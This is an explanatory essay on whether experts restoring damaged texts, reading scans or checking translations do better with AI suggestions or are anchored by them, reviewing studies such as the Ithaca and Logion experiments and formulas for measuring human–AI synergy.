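# Do experts do better with generative AI that fills in missing content, or are they anchored by it?

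## Two ways a plausible suggestion can change an expert's judgement

An AI restoration model proposes content that is missing from a damaged or unfinished text, image or document, such as letters worn off a stone, the unwritten findings in a radiology report, or a first English version of a Spanish page. An expert then accepts, corrects or rejects the proposal. Researchers in several fields have measured whether experts do better this way than alone. Some results suggest that they do better, and others suggest that they do worse.

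An Athenian decree of about 360 BC, catalogued as IG II² 116, shows how both can happen. It records an alliance between Athens and the Thessalian federation, and 378 of its letters are missing. One gap, or lacuna, removes six letters from a single word. In *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks*, Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues (2022) ran their restoration model, Ithaca, on that gap. It ranked the correct word, *symmachia* ("alliance"), first, followed by *ekklesia* ("assembly") and *proxenia* (a treaty between a state and a foreigner). In Greek, all three words have eight letters and end in the same two, so each would fill the space. The two wrong words are also ordinary vocabulary in Athenian political decrees, so an epigrapher, a scholar who studies inscriptions, has to choose among the three.

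The list can help her. Epigraphers restore a text by finding parallels, similar phrases in other inscriptions. They rely mostly on memory and, more recently, on searchable databases, where a slightly different query can miss the relevant text. Assael and colleagues built Ithaca from 78,608 Greek inscriptions, so its list may remind her of a formula she had forgotten. Having twenty candidates also helps when the model's first choice is wrong. When Ithaca restored the whole decree, its first choices differed from the standard scholarly edition 45 times, and each time the edition's reading was among the twenty. A historian who knows the period can recognize that reading, which may be why historians who had the list outscored both Ithaca and historians without it in a small experiment.

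A plausible suggestion can also end an expert's search too soon. If the first candidate has the right length and sound grammar, she may move on without opening the database. If that candidate is wrong, she has little reason to find out. The right answer may also be missing from the list. In tests on letters that researchers had deliberately hidden, Ithaca's twenty candidates included the original 78.3% of the time, so in roughly one gap in five, a scholar who only picks from the list cannot be right.

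### Automation bias

Psychologists found the same problem in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, as computers took over navigation and fault detection. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, used that term for errors people make when they treat automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". For example, a pilot might use the computer's message as a mental shortcut instead of reading the instruments that would show whether it is correct.

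*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, defines two forms of these errors. In a commission error, a person follows an automated instruction without checking it against other information, or despite other information that contradicts it, as when an epigrapher prints "assembly" because it stood first on a list. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system failed to detect it, as when a radiologist overlooks a fracture because the drafted report leaves it out.

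Skitka's first experiment shows how large both effects can be, even when an aid improves performance overall. Eighty undergraduates flew simulated flights in which they tracked a target with a joystick, watched gauges and reported their position. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and gave instructions. Of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. Those with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 events on average, against 83.68 for those without it. But on the six events that the aid missed, their accuracy was 65%, against 97% for students without the aid. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on the same screen.

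Blind trust in the aid does not explain this very well. The students relied on it even though they estimated that it caught only about 81% of events, when it caught 94%.

The two forms also respond differently to remedies. It is easier to remember to doubt a message than to check when there is no message. In Skitka's second experiment, with 144 students, a briefing on automation bias cut commission errors from 3.84 out of six to 2.59. Omission errors did not fall with the briefing, a second crew member, or the word "Verify" next to each instruction.

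These were students pressing buttons, and their errors had no consequences. But Mosier and colleagues studied pilots, and noticed that when the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had not been there. This should worry anyone who relies on an expert's own account of having checked.

### Anchoring, and the opposite error

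Anchoring is an older and more general effect that does not require a machine. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, observed that people often estimate a quantity by adjusting from an initial value, and usually adjust too little. In their best-known demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of subjects, then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25% among subjects who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Everybody could see that the number was arbitrary, and paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

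People can also generate the starting value themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1, and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then extrapolated far too little.

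An expert who forms a view before she sees any suggestion therefore brings an anchor of her own, and it can make her ignore good advice. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called this egocentric discounting. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, measured it with a simple ratio. If *i* is a person's initial estimate, *a* the advice and *f* the final estimate, then

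weight of advice = (*f* − *i*) / (*a* − *i*)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it outright. Yaniv asked 30 students for the dates of historical events, showed them another student's estimate and let them revise their answers. The average weight was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 gave the advice a weight below 0.5. In one of his sample questions, someone dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 and hears 1830 from an adviser. At a weight of 0.27, the final answer is about 1885. The canal opened in 1869, almost exactly halfway between the two guesses, so the advice would have helped more if it had been given more weight. Across the study, advice improved accuracy, but by less than it could have.

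Yaniv also found that more knowledgeable people discounted advice more heavily. His explanation is that people can recall the reasons for their own opinion but cannot see the adviser's, and that those who know more have more reasons to recall. If that carries over to experts and AI models, experts should be less easily misled by a bad suggestion and slower to profit from a good one. Only part of this holds up. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes a mammography experiment in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced readers, though less than they misled novices. The second prediction fits a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez also reviews. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, some with access to GPT-4, a model from 2023. Their median score was 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored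 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians had anchored on their first diagnosis, dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, or written poor prompts, but nobody measured which of these happened.

### Telling the errors apart

In automation bias, an expert fails to use evidence that is within reach. An anchored expert may examine the evidence carefully and still end up too close to where she started. When she discounts advice, that starting point is her own opinion. The idea of anchoring fits restoration a little loosely, because a missing word is not a number and nobody can move part of the way from "assembly" to "alliance". With words, anchoring has to mean more broadly that the first suggestion affects which alternatives come to mind and how much evidence the expert needs before dropping it.

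One experiment can easily show several of these effects at once, because participants usually see both right and wrong suggestions in the same session. They may accept some of the wrong ones and reject some of the right ones, and an average score combines both. Skitka's students did better on most events, did worse on those the aid missed, and followed bad instructions, while their total score rose by five points.

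A single wrong answer is just as ambiguous. If the epigrapher prints "assembly", she may never have checked it, she may have checked but given too little weight to the names of the two peoples in the next phrase, or she may have arrived at "assembly" without any help. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests one cause where there are several, and steers organisations towards training and new procedures, which address only some of them. Comparing her answer with the answers of epigraphers who have no list would isolate the third possibility. Separating the first two requires a record of what she looked at.

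### Why a generated guess is hard to catch

In the cockpit studies, a wrong message contradicted a gauge, so anyone who looked could see the conflict. A restoration model's errors tend to be harder to notice because of how developers train it. Assael and colleagues trained Ithaca by repeatedly hiding stretches of each inscription, up to half of the text, and adjusting the model to bring its predictions closer to the hidden letters. Ithaca has only the surviving text around a gap to go on, so its proposals tend to fit that text whether or not they match what the stonecutter carved. Wrong proposals therefore tend to look plausible to scholars, who normally spot an error because something looks off.

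Experts can also go wrong by treating a good fit as confirmation. Tversky and Kahneman described an "illusion of validity", in which people grow more confident when pieces of information agree, even if they agree only because they overlap. Their subjects felt more confident predicting the final average of a student with straight Bs than of one with a mix of As and Cs. But overlapping pieces of information allow less accurate predictions than the same number of independent ones.

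In the decree, for example, "alliance" fits well beside "Athenians" and "Thessalians", and an epigrapher may take that as support for it. But Assael and colleagues found that those two words weighed heavily in Ithaca's prediction, so she would be counting the same evidence twice. Confirmation has to come from something the model did not use, such as a surviving stroke of a lost letter or what historians know about that year's diplomacy.

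There is decent evidence, mostly from machine translation, that smooth wording by itself affects how much lay people trust an answer. Translation researchers distinguish fluency, whether a translation is well formed in the target language, from adequacy, whether it carries the meaning of the original. In *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) showed 89 Americans a series of five translations and varied the fourth. After a clumsy translation, average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31. After a fluent one with the wrong meaning, trust barely changed, even though participants then saw a correct human translation. This was a pilot with one example of each kind, and some participants may not have realised that they had been misled. In *Machine Translation Believability*, Martindale, Duh and Carpuat (2021) found that how believable a translation seems is closely related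 to its fluency, but not the same thing.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, tested decisions as well as trust. They asked 452 museum visitors to find a place from a Spanish message and its English translation. One Spanish message said that the writer had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, which pointed to a decorated floor. The English version began "Write letters and signs", which pointed to a wall of sticky notes. Errors like this misled visitors with little or no Spanish, but the 36 highly proficient visitors did about as well as with correct translations. Fluency cannot fully explain this, because visitors with no Spanish also failed to mark down a translation that mentioned a "bristle instrument". Xiao and colleagues concluded that many of them relied on the English because they had no way to judge it.

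Evidence on chatbots supports this. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) report an experiment with 308 people. Adding an explanation made people rely more on an answer, whether it was right or wrong, but they relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. People use visible flaws as a warning, so they get less warning from a model that produces fewer of them.

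For experts, this is still mostly inference. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias among doctors more likely, but found no study that tested this directly. The museum result gives some reason for optimism, since the visitors who resisted the misleading translations were those who could read the original, but an epigrapher has no original of the missing text to read.

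### What counts as right in four fields

The fields where researchers have run experiments differ greatly in how much an expert can check. In text restoration, a model proposes lost letters or words, and the right answer is what the writer wrote. Nobody can look that up for a real gap, so researchers hide letters in an undamaged passage, between one and ten at a time for the model Ithaca, and count only the original as correct. In radiology, a model marks findings on a scan or drafts the report, and the standard is the patient's actual condition. A biopsy or later scans may reveal this, but researchers often have to rely on a panel of other radiologists instead. In translation, a model writes a first version for a translator to correct. Many versions can be right, and judges rate each for adequacy and fluency. In code review, a model comments on a proposed change to a program or suggests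 a fix. A correct answer identifies a real defect or makes the program behave as intended, which programmers can partly check by running it.

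## How to test whether the expert, the model or the pair is best

Once researchers have settled what counts as a right answer, they can score three ways of working on the same items: the expert alone, the model alone, and the expert with the model. These are the three arms of the study. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, define two kinds of success. If *H*, *M* and *P* are the scores of the human, the model and the pair, then

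augmentation: *P* > *H*

synergy: *P* > the larger of *H* and *M*

Synergy is the stricter standard because the pair must outperform both the expert alone and the model alone. If the model alone is more accurate than the pair, the expert's involvement is lowering accuracy, even if she does better with the model than without it.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe two experiments that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and a model with 73% accuracy. When people had to spot fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the model, four points worse than the model alone. When they had to identify birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the model, better than either the people or the model alone. If nobody had scored the model by itself, both experiments would have looked like successes, and the hotel reviews would have looked like the bigger one, with a gain of 14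 points against 9.

Most studies leave out the model-alone arm, even though it is usually the cheapest to run because it needs no participants. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) assembled 1,955 comparisons on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, and only 171 came with a score for the model alone. The model-alone arm needs the same items, information and scoring as the expert-alone and pair arms. For a model like Ithaca, it also has to use top-1 accuracy, which is how often the first guess is right. Top-20 accuracy, which is how often the right answer is among the first twenty guesses, would count the model as right even when someone still had to pick the answer from the list.

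Where law or safety rules out a model working unsupervised, the only question is whether the pair does better than the person alone (augmentation). *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024) took this approach to the high-stakes job of marking faces in videos, but also reported the models' scores alone. On a measure that penalises both missed faces and false marks, people alone scored 94.5%. A cautious model scored 93.4% alone and 96.9% with people correcting it. A model that flagged too much scored 90.9% alone and 96.8% with people. Both pairs showed synergy, scoring higher than either people or the model alone, and the weaker model helped people almost as much as the stronger one.

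### Keep rate and correction rate

Three scores show which arm did best on one set of items with one model. To predict what would happen with another model, it helps to split the items into those the model got right and those it got wrong. Let *a* be the model's accuracy. The keep rate, *k*, is the share of its right answers that the expert leaves in place, and the correction rate, *c*, is the share of its wrong answers that she puts right. Then

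pair's accuracy = *a*·*k* + (1 − *a*)·*c*

The model alone scores *a*, so the pair beats it only if

(1 − *a*)·*c* > *a*·(1 − *k*)

The left side is the share of all items where the expert fixes an error, and the right side is the share where she spoils a right answer. Here is an expert who keeps 97% of right answers and corrects 25% of wrong ones, working with two different models:

| Model's accuracy | Errors fixed per 1,000 items | Right answers spoiled per 1,000 items | Pair's accuracy | Change from model alone |
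|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100 | 18 | 0.682 | +0.082 |
| 0.90 | 25 | 27 | 0.898 | −0.002 |

The expert fixed and spoiled answers at the same rates in both rows, but the better model gave her fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to spoil. At these rates, she stops improving on the model once its accuracy passes *c* / (*c* + 1 − *k*), or about 89%. A test that shows experts improving on this year's model is therefore weak evidence that they will improve on next year's.

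In practice, her behaviour would probably change too. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analyses seven clinical case studies and describes a "dominance trap", in which users gradually lose the habit of correcting a model that performs much better than they do. If that happened, *c* would fall as errors became rarer, and the loss in the second row would be larger unless *k* rose enough to compensate.

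Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, derive the same condition for yes-or-no decisions and show that people can reach the same accuracy by relying on a model in very different ways. They imagine people who accept a random half of the suggestions from a 70%-accurate model and so score 50%. Two changes to the interface each raise that score to 60%. With the first, people reject every wrong suggestion but also 57% of the right ones. With the second, they accept every wrong suggestion and 86% of the right ones. The accuracy scores don't show that only the first change helps people catch the model's errors. Both groups would have scored 70% by accepting every suggestion.

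Splitting the items by whether the model's advice was right can change how real results look. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to a model's advice made people more likely to follow right advice or override wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). The improvement came from following right advice more often, so it isn't evidence that explanations helped people spot errors.

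The formula needs some care outside yes-or-no tasks. A radiologist who rejects a wrong "yes" is automatically right, but an epigrapher can replace a wrong "assembly" with "treaty" when the stone had "alliance". Her correction rate should count only the errors she replaces with the right text, and a careful study also reports how often she replaces one error with another. In translation, replacing one good sentence with another should not count as spoiling a correct answer.

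### What a wrong suggestion costs

A correction rate of 25% sounds poor, but it does not show that the model misled anyone. The model may fail mostly where the stone is badly worn, and those gaps might defeat any epigrapher. To find out, researchers need an unaided baseline, which is how experts do on the same items without the model. If *u* is their unaided accuracy on the items that the model gets wrong, then

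anchoring cost = *u* − *c*

If unaided experts also restore 25% of those gaps, the wrong suggestions didn't lower the experts' accuracy. If unaided experts restore 45%, the wrong suggestions lowered it by 20 percentage points. The unaided experts' average over all gaps is the wrong comparison because it includes the easy ones.

An expert can pay this cost and still come out ahead. Suppose that unaided experts restore 70% of the gaps that a 60%-accurate model gets right, and 45% of those it gets wrong. Their overall accuracy is then 60%, the same as the model's. With the model, they keep 97% of its right answers and correct 25% of its wrong ones:

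gain where the model is right: 0.60 × (0.97 − 0.70) = 0.162

loss where the model is wrong: 0.40 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.080

The pair scores 68.2%, 8.2 points more than either the expert or the model alone. The same experts would have scored 76.2% if they could have ignored the wrong suggestions. A study can therefore find both synergy and anchoring in the same people, and reporting only one would be incomplete.

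Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, made this kind of comparison with nine radiologists. They used ten brain scans on which commercial software had marked a harmless vessel as an aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery. Each radiologist rated the same vessels with and without the false mark. The three least experienced called them certainly normal 19 times out of 30 without the mark and 7 times out of 30 with it. The three most experienced did so 19 times out of 30 both ways. Because the two groups cleared the vessels equally often without the mark, the least experienced group's poor result with it can't be put down to inexperience with difficult vessels.

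The name "anchoring cost" is a little too specific. The subtraction captures all the harm that wrong suggestions do, including harm from automation bias.

### Asking the expert twice

Many researchers get their baseline from the same person in one sitting. She answers, sees the suggestion, and answers again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, built two widely used measures on this procedure:

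relative AI reliance = the share of cases in which she switches to the right answer, out of those where she began wrong and the model was right

relative self-reliance = the share of cases in which she stays with the right answer, out of those where she began right and the model was wrong

Cases in which the expert and the model agreed from the start are left out, because nobody can tell whether the expert relied on the model or just had the same opinion.

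These measures fit the formula above quite well. On items the model gets wrong, an expert's correction rate is about *u*, the probability that she starts with the right answer, times her relative self-reliance. For the expert who goes from 45% to 25%, relative self-reliance is about 0.56, so she gives up nearly half of her right answers when the model contradicts them. The match is inexact because a wrong suggestion can sometimes help. An epigrapher who first thinks of "treaty" might see "assembly" on the list, realise that neither fits, and arrive at "alliance". Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases because they treat them as collaboration rather than reliance, but a study of restoration should count them.

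They also give a condition for the pair to come out ahead. If *IA* is the number of cases where she begins right and the model is wrong, and *CA* the number where she begins wrong and the model is right, then

relative self-reliance × *IA* > (1 − relative AI reliance) × *CA*

This guarantees only that the pair beats the model. In their own experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, using a set on which the model was right exactly half the time. Those who saw plain advice scored 53.9% afterwards, which beat the model's 50%. But they had scored 55.5% before they saw the advice. To beat the unaided human as well, the answers she repairs must outnumber those she abandons:

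relative AI reliance × *CA* > (1 − relative self-reliance) × *IA*

These people repaired only 30% of the answers they could have repaired, and abandoned 28% of those they should have kept.

Asking experts for an answer both before and after they see the suggestion has its own drawback, because it changes the task. An expert who has already worked on the problem is better prepared to notice a bad suggestion, but may also cling to her first answer, as Yaniv's advice-takers did. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this is why their participants accepted so little good advice. Schoeffer and colleagues found some direct evidence for this effect when they reanalysed an image-classification experiment by Tejeda et al. People who answered before seeing the suggestion accepted fewer suggestions, and ended up less accurate, than people who saw it from the start.

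*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how well people tell good advice from bad, and 20 of them asked participants to answer before seeing the advice. The results of those 20 studies apply best to workplaces where experts also commit to an answer first. If radiologists normally open scans with the AI's marks already on them, the better test shows them the marks immediately and measures unaided performance in a separate session or with other radiologists.

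### Design choices that can tilt the result

**Seeded errors.** A good model makes few mistakes, so researchers often add wrong suggestions on purpose or pick items on which the model failed. Schemmer and colleagues chose reviews on which their model's accuracy was 50%, down from 86%. This gives a much better estimate of the correction rate, but it makes the pair's overall score a poor guide to how they would perform with the real model. The expert with a keep rate of 97% and a correction rate of 25% would score 61% in such a study, 11 points above the model, although she would slightly harm a model with 90% accuracy. Readers can put the real model's accuracy into the formula if her behaviour would stay the same. It may not, since someone who sees errors in half the suggestions has good reason to start checking.

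The kind of error matters as well as the rate. Kim, Schramm and colleagues took real false alarms by the software from a clinic's records, which is better than inventing them. But they did not test aneurysms that the software had missed. The students in Skitka's study handled wrong instructions and missed events differently, so a study of false alarms cannot replace a study of omissions.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues first showed their radiologists five cases that the software had marked correctly, to build trust. This imitates a hospital where the software has worked well for months. It also makes the first false alarm more persuasive than it would be to someone new to the software, so a study should report what participants had already seen and what they knew about the model's accuracy.

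Many experiments never tell participants whether their answers were right, so participants cannot learn when the model fails. A reanalysis in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) found that explanations were associated with synergy in experiments that gave feedback and with losses in those that did not. This correlation across different experiments is not proof that feedback made the difference, but it suggests that short studies without feedback may underestimate what experienced users can do. However, epigraphers rarely get feedback when they fill real gaps.

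Seven of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a simulated model whose suggestions the researchers controlled, which makes it easy to balance right and wrong answers. But invented mistakes may be cruder, and so easier to catch, than those of a generative model, which tend to fit their surroundings. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices. Their results are a weak guide to experts, who know more and, as Yaniv found, may discount good advice more heavily.

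In a crossover study, every expert handles every item both with and without the model. This removes differences in skill between groups and provides an unaided baseline on the same items. However, experts may remember items they have already seen. Kim, Schramm and colleagues therefore left a washout period of at least four weeks between sessions. In each session, each radiologist read half the scans with the software and half without it, so that practice could not favour one condition. Four weeks may be enough to forget one brain scan among many, but a historian could easily remember a striking inscription for longer. Giving each item to some experts with the model and to others without it avoids this problem, but takes more experts.

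**Case mix.** Only about 2% of people have a cerebral aneurysm. Kim, Schramm and colleagues estimate that at that rate, software of typical accuracy would raise a false alarm on about 16% of scans, so most of its marks would be wrong. Radiologists at work might learn to dismiss the marks, including the occasional correct one. A balanced test set like theirs, in which half the scans had a false alarm and the other half had only correct marks, would not reveal this. A set of only difficult items has a similar problem, because it leaves out the routine ones on which an expert might spoil right answers by changing them unnecessarily.

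**Time pressure.** Experts in a study usually have one task and know that somebody will check their answers. Kim, Schramm and colleagues think their radiologists probably read more thoroughly than usual because they were told to look for aneurysms. Such conditions probably raise the correction rate. Studies should also record time, because the main benefit can be speed. These radiologists took 136 seconds per scan with the software and 179 without it. A study that sets no time limit and measures only accuracy would miss a gain like that, and one with a short limit may find that the pair does better merely because the model saves time.

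Kim, Schramm and colleagues planned their sample size by number of readings and collected 360, but all their findings about novices came from three residents. We can learn less about residents in general from thirty ratings by three residents than from one rating by each of thirty, because one unusually trusting resident among three could produce much of the effect.

The number of wrong suggestions matters just as much. A model with 90% accuracy makes only ten errors in 100 items. If an expert corrects a quarter of them, her true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to about half. Schoeffer and colleagues calculated how often a pair would beat its model by luck alone. If people cannot tell right suggestions from wrong ones, and accept seven out of ten from a model that is right on seven, the pair beats the model 18.3% of the time. A longer test does not always help.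 If such people accept 95 of 100 suggestions from a model with 60% accuracy, the pair wins 31.4% of the time, because the result depends on only five rejections and three correct ones are enough.

### Better discrimination or a shifted threshold

An expert can catch more of a model's errors without getting better at recognizing them. If her manager warns her that the model is unreliable, she may lower her threshold for rejecting suggestions and so reject more of both the right and the wrong ones. Her correction rate then rises and her keep rate falls. Whether this makes the pair more accurate depends on how good the model is. If she had become better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, one rate would rise while the other held steady.

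In radiology, the equivalent figures are sensitivity, the share of real findings that a reader detects, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that she clears. With the software, Kim, Schramm and colleagues' novices raised their sensitivity from 0.69 to 1.00, while their specificity went from 0.81 to 0.66. They may simply have become readier to call something an aneurysm. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of decisions under uncertainty, offers a rough check. It measures discrimination as

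*d*′ = *z*(sensitivity) − *z*(1 − specificity)

where *z* converts a proportion into a distance along a bell curve. The novices' unaided *d*′ was about 1.37. If they had kept that ability and only lowered their threshold until specificity fell to 0.66, their sensitivity would have risen to about 0.83. They reached 1.00, so a shifted threshold would not explain all of the gain.

This is weaker evidence of skill than it seems. The fall in specificity was not statistically significant, so its true size is uncertain. More importantly, the software had marked the aneurysms correctly on half the scans in the test set, so a reader who copied every mark would have found all the aneurysms on those scans. The novices did discriminate better with the marks, but the test set may have made the software look more reliable at finding aneurysms than it is in a clinic.

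### Why "the better of the two" is too hard a test

Synergy means that the pair performs better than the expert or the model alone, whichever is truly better. Researchers do not know which one is truly better, so they usually compare the pair with the higher of the two observed scores. In a small study, this benchmark is too high on average.

Suppose the model is truly better than the expert. Its observed score will be too high in some studies and too low in others, and these errors cancel out on average. But whenever the expert scores higher, the researchers use her score as the benchmark instead. The benchmark can therefore be higher than the model's observed score but never lower, so on average it is at least as high as the model's true accuracy. *Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning* (2021) gives a formal proof for any number of competitors, in the context of machine learning.

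The bias from using the higher of the expert's and the model's scores as the benchmark is largest when the two are equally good. If both have a true accuracy of 70%, and each restores 50 gaps with independent errors, the higher score will average about 73.7%. A pair with a true accuracy of 72% is better than either alone, but will score nearly two points below that benchmark on average. With 1,000 gaps, the benchmark is only about 0.8 points too high. The bias also shrinks if the expert and the model tend to fail on the same gaps, and it nearly vanishes if one of them is clearly better. It grows if researchers compare the pair with the best of several experts, picked after the scores are in.

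No correction works in every case. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) notes that no general unbiased estimator exists for the largest of several averages, even if each average is estimated without bias. In practice, researchers can use earlier data to decide in advance whether the expert or the model is the stronger baseline. They can also report the pair's margin over each separately, with its uncertainty.

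If the pair wins despite this handicap, the evidence in its favor is stronger. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who made stock decisions with the help of a language model scored 0.534 on average, against 0.484 for the better of the person and the model working separately. The people alone, the model alone and the pairs all faced the same demand. The analysis resampled participants rather than single decisions, because one person's decisions resemble each other. A gain this large would occur by chance about 1 time in 10,000.

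### A checklist for reading a study

- Did the expert, the model and the pair all work on the same items? Without a model-alone score, the study can show augmentation but not synergy.
- Does it report the keep rate and the correction rate separately?
- Did unaided experts attempt the items that the model got wrong?
- How accurate was the model in the study, and what does the formula give for the accuracy of the model now in use?
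- Did the errors come from a real model, and did they include omissions?
- Were the participants experts, doing their usual work at something like their usual speed?
- Did they see the suggestion before or after forming their own view, and what had they learned about the model by then?
- If they caught more errors, did they also reject more right answers?
- How many experts and how many wrong suggestions does the result depend on?
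- If the pair lost to "the better of the two", was the margin larger than the bias in that benchmark?

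## Experiments with historians and philologists who restore damaged texts

Text restoration is one of the few fields where researchers have scored experts alone, the model alone, and experts working with the model. But these studies included few experts and mostly reported averages. They provide decent evidence that historians benefit from these models, but much weaker evidence on whether wrong suggestions mislead them.

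### How researchers train and score a restoration model

Researchers train and score restoration models by hiding surviving letters and having the model predict them. Assael and colleagues tested Ithaca only on inscriptions whose catalogue number ends in 3, a digit unrelated to their content, and excluded those inscriptions from training. They also deleted words and swapped sentences in the training texts, so that the same inscription was different each time the model processed it.

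To fill a gap, Ithaca assigns a probability to each possible letter at each missing position. It fills in the most probable letter first, then the next, keeping up to 100 partial answers as it goes. It then ranks the completed answers by probability and shows the historian the top 20.

A near miss counts as wrong in top-1 accuracy, so researchers also report the character error rate, the number of single-letter changes needed to turn the guess into the original, divided by the length of the gap. Neither score distinguishes a plausible mistake from nonsense. In the Athenian decree, guessing "assembly" instead of "alliance" gets all six missing letters wrong, so the error rate is 100%, the same as for six random wrong letters.

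Measured accuracy depends heavily on the length of the gaps. Assael and colleagues averaged results for gaps of one to ten letters, giving each length equal weight. *Apollo Restore* (McGovern, Dolganov and colleagues, 2026), which describes a newer model for Greek, reports that gaps of one to three letters made up about 69% of its labelled test data. Specialists usually fill such gaps without help, so a plain average mostly measures easy cases. Ithaca's top-1 accuracy was 61.8% in its own paper, but 17.8% when McGovern and colleagues tested it on a different collection of inscriptions, with gaps of up to 20 letters and equal weight for each length.

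### Two graduate students with Ithaca's list

Assael and colleagues tested Ithaca with two graduate students of ancient history, who had seven years of training and specialized in Greek inscriptions. Without Ithaca's suggestions, the students could still search its training texts for parallels. They averaged 50 restorations in two hours and got 25.3% exactly right. Ithaca's top-ranked restoration was correct 61.8% of the time. When the students saw Ithaca's 20 candidates, they got 71.7% right, about ten points more than the model alone.

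The paper does not report how often the students kept Ithaca's right first guesses or corrected its wrong ones, but the formula for the pair's accuracy limits the possible rates. If the students kept every right first guess, they must have corrected about 26% of the wrong ones; if they kept 95%, they must have corrected about 34%. Ithaca's list included the right answer 78.3% of the time, so when the first guess was wrong, the answer was further down the list in about 43% of cases. If all the corrections came from the list, these rates mean the students found the answer in roughly 60% to 80% of those cases. On the same assumption, they must have kept at least 89% of Ithaca's right first guesses, because if they had lost more, even choosing perfectly from the rest of the list would not have made up the difference.

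These figures are approximate because the sample was small and the students saw only a subset of the test items, while Ithaca's score comes from the full set. If the students made about 100 restorations in total using the list, their score of 71.7% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, nearly as large as their lead over the model.

The averages also cannot be used to measure anchoring, because the unaided students' 25.3% covers all gaps, and we would need their score on the gaps that Ithaca got wrong. The published scores fit two extremes, though neither is likely. If all the unaided students' successes were on gaps that Ithaca also got right, its wrong suggestions did not lower students' scores. If all their successes were on gaps that Ithaca got wrong, they restored about 66% of those gaps unaided, and seeing Ithaca's list lowered that score by more than 30 percentage points.

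The unaided score is probably low partly because the students spent less than two and a half minutes on each gap. *Restoring ancient text using deep learning* (Assael, Sommerschield and Prag, 2019) used the same kind of baseline for Pythia, Ithaca's predecessor. In that study, two doctoral students worked at the same pace and had a character error rate of 57.3%, close to the 59.6% in the Ithaca study.

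Assael and colleagues wrote in their methods section that the experiment was meant to gauge the difficulty of the task and the potential for cooperation, not to compare historians directly with machine learning. They added that the two students were not a proxy for all historians, since they considered them more capable than the average ancient historian but not yet equal to the few established specialists. But in the abstract they wrote that Ithaca improved the accuracy of "historians" from 25% to 72%, which a reader could easily take as a finding about the profession.

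### A philologist who answered before he looked

In *Logion*, Cowen-Breen, Brooks and colleagues (2023) used the design of the Ithaca experiment but replaced the graduate students with Johannes Haubold, a professional philologist. The gaps came from the works of Michael Psellus, an 11th-century Byzantine author, and Haubold had already published corrections to Psellus's text. The change points to a weakness in the earlier test, since a model that helps two students in a hurry may still have little to offer a scholar who knows the author well.

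Haubold spent seven hours on 48 gaps, which Cowen-Breen and colleagues consider fast for a philologist. For each gap, he had about 234 words of text, the title of the work, and a searchable corpus of Greek literature that excluded that work. He wrote an answer, looked at the model's ten best guesses and their probabilities, and then kept his answer or changed it.

| | Ithaca | Logion |
|---|---|---|
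| Experts | Two graduate students | One professional philologist |
| Unaided time per gap | About 2.4 minutes | Under 9 minutes, including the second answer |
| Expert alone | 25.3% | 64.6% |
| Model's first guess | 61.8% | 58.3% |
| Expert with the model's list | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| Right answer somewhere on the list | 78.3% (20 guesses) | 85.4% (10 guesses) |

The two columns measure different tasks. The gaps in the Logion test were whole words from a prolific prose author, while those in the Ithaca test were runs of letters from inscriptions of many kinds. Still, Haubold did better than Logion's first guess before he saw any suggestions, so the fact that the students did worse than Ithaca doesn't show that experts typically would.

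Haubold also showed synergy, but the numbers are small. He had 31 gaps right before he saw the list and 36 afterwards. Cowen-Breen and colleagues published only the totals, so we don't know how many answers he changed from right to wrong. If he corrected five answers and got none newly wrong, a change that lopsided would happen by chance about 1 time in 16. If he corrected six and got one newly wrong, it would happen about 1 time in 8. Some of the gain could also have come from thinking about each gap a second time.

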